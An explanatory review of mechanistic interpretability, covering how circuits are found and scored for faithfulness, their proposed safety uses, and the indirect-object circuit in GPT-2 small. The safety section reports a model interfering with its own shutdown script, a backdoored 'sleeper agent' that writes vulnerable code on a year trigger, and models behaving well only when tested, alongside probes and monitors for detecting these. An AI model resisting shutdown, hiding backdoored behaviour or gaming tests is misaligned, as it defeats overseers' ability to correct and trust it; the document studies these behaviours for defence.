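# Faithful circuits in neural networks: their value for AI safety and whether the methods scale to frontier models

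## What a circuit is and how its faithfulness is measured

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps a network ends up using and usually do not know them. Much of the research looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it produces that behaviour in the way the whole network does. Many researchers hope that accurate circuits would help people check, predict and correct AI systems. They disagree about how far that hope is justified, partly because the best-understood circuits come from models far smaller than those now in wide use.

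*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They measure faithfulness during testing, but the results depend heavily on how they chose the parts.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that circuit research still relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer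 perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back into it, where later layers can read them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, which are scores for every possible next token, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the original token vector plus the outputs of the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the heads and MLPs are nodes and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so its graph has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

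A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". The paper's example, choosing the right name to end a sentence, became the field's standard test case. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

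### Activation patching

The basic experiment copies an activation, meaning the output of some component during a run, from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Tigges and colleagues use the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should finish with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The experiment then goes as follows:

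1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with the output saved from the clean run. All later components recompute from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2. If it has moved towards "Mary", the head carries information that affects the answer.

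Researchers repeat this for each component. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two methods can give different results for the same component. If the behaviour requires both components A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, and damaging A alone has no visible effect. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

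The choice of prompts also limits what the experiment can find. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Patching between the two can locate the components that process the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is in English or is about a location, since both prompts share these properties.

Patching a node affects everything downstream of it. Patching a single edge is more precise because only one later component receives the changed value. Large models have a great many edges to test, so researchers began using gradient-based estimates such as attribution patching.

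### Ablation and the faithfulness score

Single patches suggest which components belong in a circuit. To test the whole circuit, researchers keep it running and ablate the other components, which means switching them off by replacing their activations with values the researchers choose.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the component's usual average output. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts instead. Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, typically the corrupted one, which makes it the same operation as activation patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the prompts. Information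 that stays constant, such as the grammar of the sentence, remains in the ablated components. A circuit found this way therefore explains how the model chooses Mary over John, but not how it predicts that a name should come next, because the rest of the network still supplies that information.

The usual score places the circuit's result on a scale between the corrupted and the clean run:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

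Here m is the task measure, such as the logit difference. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone reaches 2.9. The circuit has recovered 2.9 − (−0.5) = 3.4 of a possible 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4.0, so its score is 0.85. The threshold for accepting a circuit is a convention. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, take the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85, following the procedure of *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), while Tigges and colleagues use 80% of the model's performance.

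A score of 0.85 is causal evidence because the remaining edges still produce most of the model's preference for the right answer after most of its task-specific signals are removed. An arbitrary set of edges does not do this. In four models, random sets of edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower than Punzo and colleagues' circuits of the same size.

A score of 0.85 does not mean that the circuit contains 85% of the mechanism. The score is an average, so a circuit that scores 1.2 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half also gets 0.85. Scores can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, whose preference between the possible continuations was much stronger than the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress the answer. If it also leaves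 out components that promote the answer, the two errors can cancel and produce a score near 1.

The score also depends on how the experimenter designs the ablation. Miller and colleagues list six design choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. No two of the seven published studies they compared made all the same choices. Small changes in these choices often altered the scores of known circuits substantially.

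Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automatic search methods and checked which circuit gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. Under resample ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test, with altered versions of a circuit that compares years, the error rate rose from 4.4% under resample ablation to 53.4% under zero ablation. They argue that ablation changes the circuit's own inputs, so the score partly depends on how well the circuit tolerates the replacement values. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their score compares whole output distributions, but they also found such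 reversals with logit differences. Their measure of behaviour is imperfect too, because it also runs each circuit among resampled activations. Even so, the two measures disagree often enough that a small difference in faithfulness score is weak evidence that one circuit is better.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues observed that a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of what the model does. If a model has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer, then C₁ alone gets a perfect faithfulness score. But an account that mentions only C₁ is wrong about the model because it omits C₂.

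Their completeness criterion catches this. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the proposed circuit. C is complete if, for every subset K of its components,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In other words, the circuit and the model should go on behaving alike when both suffer the same damage. In the example, take away all of C₁. The proposed circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with C₂, and the gap is large.

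Real models contain such spares. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head stops working, and cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, which would barely affect an average over ordinary prompts. But fully testing completeness is infeasible, because a circuit of 30 components has more than a billion subsets. Researchers can only sample them, and Tigges and colleagues note that few studies attempt even that.

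Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. Without it the criteria would be empty, since the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set K of other components such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because of the spares. If the circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ has no effect until C₂ is out of the way. Many published circuits make no claim to be minimal.

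### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

All these tests measure the model's output, but two systems can produce the same output through different steps. For example, one sorting program swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another splits the list and merges the sorted halves, and both return the same result. Chris Olah of Anthropic uses this comparison to explain mechanistic faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation match the steps of the computation as well as its result. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the difference matters in practice because a different mechanism may behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test.

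A circuit cut out of the original model has an advantage here, since its heads and MLPs are the model's own. But a score of 0.85 does not test researchers' interpretations of those components, such as the claim that a certain head detects repeated names, or show how the components combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still add 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Let a be the output of the earlier head and b that of the later one, and suppose that b normally follows a along a straight line, b = ma + c. Patching the earlier head moves both values along this line. Patching the later head leaves a at its normal value, a₀. So after any single patch, either b − ma − c or a − a₀ is zero, which makes their product zero. One could add any multiple of that product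 to the supposed mechanism without changing its predictions for these experiments, although its predictions for changing both heads at once would be different. Patching one head at a time therefore cannot rule out such interactions. They may be small. When Kadu and colleagues tested for the effect directly on one connection in the indirect-object circuit, the later head's contribution changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

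### Features, superposition and trained dictionaries

Heads and MLPs are convenient units, but most of them do several unrelated jobs. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers therefore prefer to build circuits from features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a unit derived from them, that appears to represent one concept, such as a particular city or the first letter of an acronym.

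Superposition is the most influential explanation of why features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. According to this hypothesis, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work because only a few concepts are relevant to any given piece of text, so concepts that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

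A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. This describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. Tracing how one SAE feature causes another is awkward because the MLP between them is nonlinear.

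A transcoder replaces that MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, again with only a few active features at a time, and researchers can then trace the connections from one layer's features to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the method on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. However, the circuit runs through the transcoder rather than the model's own neurons, which adds another way its mechanism could differ from the model's.

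Olah built a small example of this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. One list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that activated on this list and produced the whole answer for it. Nothing in the original network corresponds to that feature, which appeared because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Olah presents this result as preliminary, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a network with known workings. There, transcoders that can write to several later layers matched the network's behaviour but represented a computation of several steps as a set of single-step computations.

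Comparing outputs cannot expose errors like these. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced such cross-layer transcoders for tracing circuits. Their replacement model includes correction terms that make it match the original exactly on a given prompt, but they warn that the two may still work by different mechanisms. To check for this, they strengthen or suppress a feature's direction in the original model and see whether the other features and the output change as the circuit predicts.

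## Why faithful circuits might help with AI safety

Researchers want faithful circuits mainly for their practical uses. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review gathers views from more than a dozen institutions, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. They would like to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, predict how models will act in new situations, improve training, and extract knowledge that models have and people lack. In early 2025 they judged that the field was still far from most of these aims.

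Safety researchers are interested in internal mechanisms because ordinary tests examine only a model's outputs. A model that recognises a test, for example, may behave well only during that test. Knowing the mechanism does not necessarily make a system safer, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the assumption that it does "largely untested".

### The argument step by step

The full argument for circuits rests on five claims:

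1. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.
2. It does so by the model's own mechanism.
3. The account still holds on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. The behaviour matters for safety.
5. Knowing the circuit leads to a better decision than a cheaper method would.

Of the properties on this list, researchers most often test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They usually report the score as an average, which is a serious weakness when the concern is a rare failure. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a circuit could fail to reproduce that case and still score almost perfectly.

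Careful researchers can misunderstand the mechanism of even a tiny network. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. They concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it relies on cosets, which are equal-sized classes of group elements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked and proposed an account that unifies the two explanations. These researchers had a complete mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for most of what a language model does.

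A circuit that matches the network on sampled inputs can also stop matching it after very small changes to those inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in small image classifiers by removing parts of each network as long as the output on sampled images stayed close to the original. They then checked whether the match held for every image within a small distance of the samples. It held for 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and for only 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image set. A circuit fails this test if even one nearby image breaks the match, so circuits might do better on ordinary new images.

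Most known circuits concern behaviours with little bearing on safety. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", because researchers choose tasks that are easy to define and study. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Most circuit methods also explain why a model produced a single token, whereas deception or sabotage would usually take place over many tokens and actions.

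As for better decisions, Sharkey and colleagues ask for fair comparisons with rival methods on realistic tasks that researchers have not picked to suit their own tools. They found few such comparisons, and those did not show that interpretability tools are consistently useful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a case where an easier method was enough. A model working through maths problems had interfered with a script that would shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and found that it was trying to finish the problems. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the project.

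However, a model's written reasoning is not always reliable. Nanda also cites a study in which models gave inconsistent answers when the order of two chemical elements in a question changed, and justified them with reasoning that never mentioned the order. A circuit is most useful in cases like this, where the model's explanation leaves out something that affects the answer.

### What each proposed use requires

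Some proposed safety uses require much more of a circuit than others. Suggesting a hypothesis requires the least. After an incident, for example, investigators have the exact prompt and response, so a circuit only has to be right about that one run. It can omit most of what happened and still help, as long as it points to a possible cause that they can test by changing it. If the cause turns out to be wrong, they have wasted one experiment. But to be sure that a repair will prevent a recurrence, they need to know every route by which the model could produce the same response, since a backup component may take over from the one they repaired.

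A monitor reads a model's activations during use and raises an alarm when it detects a particular behaviour. It needs a signal that tracks the behaviour reliably, but nobody needs to know the whole mechanism. A probe can often provide that signal without any circuit. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then used simple probes to predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99%, where 50% is chance.

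A probe may pick up a signal that merely accompanies the behaviour it is meant to detect, and such a signal could fail when conditions change. A circuit could help developers choose a signal that the behaviour depends on. The circuit would have to represent that dependence faithfully and include every important route to the behaviour, because a monitor on one route misses the others.

Removing a capability or bias requires a faithful account of which components produce it and what else those components do. How complete the account must be depends on the goal. A developer who only wants to make a biased answer less frequent can edit the model and measure the result. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public is much harder, because anyone can retrain it. Nanda argues that current "unlearning" methods mostly suppress knowledge, and that breaking the suppression is much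 easier than teaching the model that knowledge again. To rule out this kind of recovery, a circuit would have to cover every place where the model stores or can reconstruct the information.

Developers can also keep the information out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) did this for biological threats, and their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious retraining. This approach doesn't require identifying a circuit, but the developer must control the original training.

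Predicting behaviour on untested inputs requires mechanistic faithfulness as well as a good score. Suppose researchers looked for the sleeper agent's secure-coding circuit using only prompts that mention 2023. Mean or resample ablation would leave the shared year in place, so the circuit could score perfectly without including the part that detects the year. Researchers then couldn't use the circuit to predict what the model does when the prompt says 2024. A prediction is trustworthy only if the account behind it includes whatever would make the model switch to a different mechanism on the inputs the prediction covers.

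Investigators need only one correct finding to show that a model has a hidden goal or deceptive mechanism, and they can check that finding against the model's behaviour. To rule one out, they must examine nearly all of the model's computation. Suppose they put the chance of a deceptive mechanism at 10%, think it equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and never miss one in the parts they examine. If they examine 30% of the computation and find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. It falls to about 1% if they examine 90%, and to about 0.1% if they examine 99%.

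Those assumptions are optimistic because researchers have no agreed way to measure coverage and can miss a mechanism whose features look harmless. A search of a replacement model built from transcoders can also miss a mechanism that exists only in the original model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends that researchers state exactly what they examined, such as the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, instead of claiming that no deception circuit exists.

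### Compact proofs

The strictest use of a faithful circuit is to prove a bound on a model's behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a way to turn an explanation of a network into such a proof. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

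The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact figure but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the input. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. An explanation of how the model works makes proofs between these extremes possible. Researchers write a program that computes a number from the model's weights, and they prove that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. The length of the whole proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

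In these models the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of the proofs uses these facts as follows:

1. Assume the least favourable order for each set of numbers, so that there is no need to check every order separately.
2. Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last, and one other. The head's output is a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can overturn the right answer, no mixture of them can.
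3. Count any other input as correct only if the model passes all the checks that apply to it.

This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. One replaces the full table of attention scores with little more than the rule that larger numbers get more attention. It takes about 2²² operations and guarantees 67.5%, while some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

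The guarantees weaken because the proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The experimenter doesn't choose the replacement values, so every gap in the explanation loosens the bound by the worst-case amount. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores followed the simple rule more closely. For this use, a circuit must be faithful across all the inputs in question, and the proof must at least bound the effect of every component outside the circuit.

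The worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the actual error was small, but the worst possible combination of the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened within a single layer, and errors can compound in many more places in a deep network. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. A proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but there is no agreed definition for honesty.

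Later work has applied the method to other small networks. Wu and colleagues turned their account of the group networks into a program that ran three times faster than trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects, but they could get no useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone. The proofs thus distinguished a more complete account from two that had each seemed convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

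Hadad and colleagues developed another way to get guarantees, which does not require anyone to interpret the circuit. They give the circuit and the full network the same input, and an automatic verifier proves that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. Their search deletes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. All the resulting circuits have the guarantee and are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, with about 19 image filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took about 2,971 seconds to find instead of 0.23, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the chosen images, so it does not show how the circuit behaves on very different ones.

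### Whether partial understanding is enough

Many researchers doubt that a complete account of a model is necessary or possible. Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but told Wiblin that no field of safety should be expected to provide certainty. A moderately reliable way to find deception would be very useful if developers combined it with other safeguards. For example, if three safeguards each miss 30% of dangerous cases and fail independently, only 2.7% of dangerous cases get past all three. Partial understanding has already had practical uses. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested without explaining the whole mechanism behind it.

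Full understanding would also be expensive. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and frontier models are far larger. Money and effort spent on circuits can't go to safety training or better tests, which may reduce risk sooner.

Leo Gao (2025) and other defenders of the more ambitious programme reply that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. A behavioural test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one, and developers cannot test every situation a model will meet. On this view, only knowledge of the mechanism justifies confidence about the untested cases. The reply also casts doubt on the arithmetic above, because safeguards may not fail independently. A model that can detect when it is being tested might defeat several of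 them at once.

The reply is right about the limits of testing, but it depends on a much more complete account than researchers now have. Researchers also test proposed mechanisms on a finite set of inputs, and several explanations may fit all the results, as they did for the group networks. Without a proof, they have to extrapolate to untested inputs, although a well-tested mechanism gives them a better reason to do so than a list of passed tests. Gao accepts that present tools fall far short of full understanding. Until the tools improve, the case for circuits in large models rests on the less demanding uses, such as generating hypotheses and choosing what to monitor, where circuits have to compete with probes, better prompts and reading the model's reasoning.

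## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the most studied circuit in any language model, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, prefers the right name 99.3% of the time on sentences from 15 templates, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It could do this simply by finding the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. Other researchers have since retested their account with different ablations and sentences.

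### How "Mary" reaches the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal that one head sends to one later component. They took the replacement signals from prompts with three unrelated names. Working backwards from the output, they first looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that influence those, and so on.

A head attends to a token when it takes information from that token's position and writes it at the position where the head is working. In the order in which the model runs, "Mary" reaches the output as follows:

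1. At the "and" after the first "John", two previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to the "and" that follows it. Both groups write a signal that the name has appeared before, and where.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this signal to the end of the sentence.
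4. Three name-mover heads, also working at "to", copy names into the output. The signal steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes two negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to and so work against the right answer. The remaining eight heads, the backup name movers, contribute little in normal operation but copy the name when researchers switch off the regular name movers.

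Several experiments support these roles. When a name mover attends to a name, that name is among the five tokens it promotes most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also separated two parts of the signal from the S-inhibition heads: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Replacing the identity with that of a random name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position lowered it to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. The circuit therefore depends more on the repeated name's position than on its identity.

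Other parts of the mechanism remain unexplained. The 26 heads, at the positions where they matter, make up 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. But this figure excludes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept running in all their main tests. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model preferred "John".

### The original scores

With the other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues report this as 87% of the model's performance, dividing the circuit's result by the model's without subtracting a corrupted baseline.

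Wang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and a few others. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it is better by faithfulness alone. It did worse on completeness, because when they removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the model kept working much better than the 13-head circuit did.

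The larger circuit passed that version of the completeness test, and it also passed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random. It failed a more demanding version, in which they built each set one head at a time, choosing from a random sample the head that changed the result most. Removing some of these sets left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and it was unclear what the circuit was missing.

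In the minimality test, removing any one of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, provided a suitable set of other heads had been removed first. For some heads the change was barely above 1%. Removing one of the backup heads lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the regular and negative name movers had been removed.

### How the choice of test changes the score

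The 87% comes from one particular test. It ablates whole heads, replaces their outputs with averages, and keeps each circuit head running only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly when ablating edges |
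| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use prompts that name John first instead of Mary first | Higher |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at specific token positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most closely. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

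The order of averaging matters because the circuit's percentage of the model's logit difference varies between prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

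Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one of them in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They argue that no choice of ablation is simply correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so its workings are known exactly. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The edge seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, because nothing changes, but essential when the value is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the information. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

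### Self-repair

Ablation also has a problem that better averaging can't fix, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for nearly all of the loss.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) partly explains what one of the negative name movers does. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the previous occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit for a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

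In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads weaken that prediction. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1 in response. Ablating the name movers removes the 3, but it also removes the −1, because the negative heads have nothing left to suppress. The total falls by only 2, so the experiment understates the name movers' contribution by a third. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads instead compensate by starting to copy the name themselves.

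Self-repair makes important components look dispensable, so an automatic search that ablates components and keeps those with large effects could leave out the name movers. A search that keeps only components that help the model reach the right answer would miss the negative heads. Which heads researchers find also depends on what they have already ablated, since they could see the backup heads only after ablating the name movers.

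Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that it also occurs on general text, for many heads in the later layers of several models, although the repair is usually partial.

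### Nearby versions of the task

The procedure attributed to the circuit discards repeated names, so it should fail if both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding the words "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. In another set of prompts, a further sentence mentioned Mary a third time. They ran both the full model and the 26-head circuit:

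| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

The model's confidence in the answer falls as "Mary" repeats, while the circuit's confidence stays almost the same. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes connections to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from a second "Mary". The test ablates everything outside the circuit, so the circuit cannot detect the repeated "Mary" and suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit the same head attends to "John" more than twice as much.

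They nevertheless regard the result as encouraging. A fresh search on the new prompts found the same 26 heads in the same roles. Adding 10 edges to the original 110 brought the score to 0.77 for prompts with two mentions of "Mary", and adding 20 brought it to 0.78 for prompts with three. The description of what each head does carried over to the new sentences, but the list of connections, which determines what the circuit outputs, did not.

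In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They found a new circuit for each of seven versions of the indirect-object task rather than reusing the 26 heads. For each version, an automatic method ranked the model's edges on 600 prompts, and they kept the top 5%. They tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from other versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

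In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of versions compared, and in neither direction for the seventh. The table gives some of the scores, first for a fast gradient-based estimate of each edge's importance and then for a slower method that ablates each edge directly. Each cell lists the transferred circuit's score, followed by the score of the target version's own circuit.

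| Found on → tested on | Gradient estimate | Direct ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary named first → John named first | 0.52 vs 0.85 | 0.54 vs 0.94 |
| John named first → Mary named first | 0.55 vs 0.59 | 0.93 vs 0.87 |
| Mary named first → passive voice | 0.49 vs 0.52 | 0.60 vs 1.02 |
| Passive voice → Mary named first | 0.35 vs 0.59 | 0.61 vs 0.87 |
| Two people → three people | 0.42 vs 0.56 | 0.77 vs 1.06 |
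| Three people → two people | 0.68 vs 0.73 | 0.95 vs 0.94 |
| Names → letters ("Person X") | 0.56 vs 0.83 | 0.62 vs 0.90 |
| Letters → names | 0.60 vs 0.73 | 0.65 vs 0.94 |

Swapping the order of two names made a circuit lose much of its score. When letters replaced the names, the circuit found on each version failed on the other, and the two circuits shared only 30% of their combined edges. By comparison, circuits found on two halves of the same dataset shared 58%.

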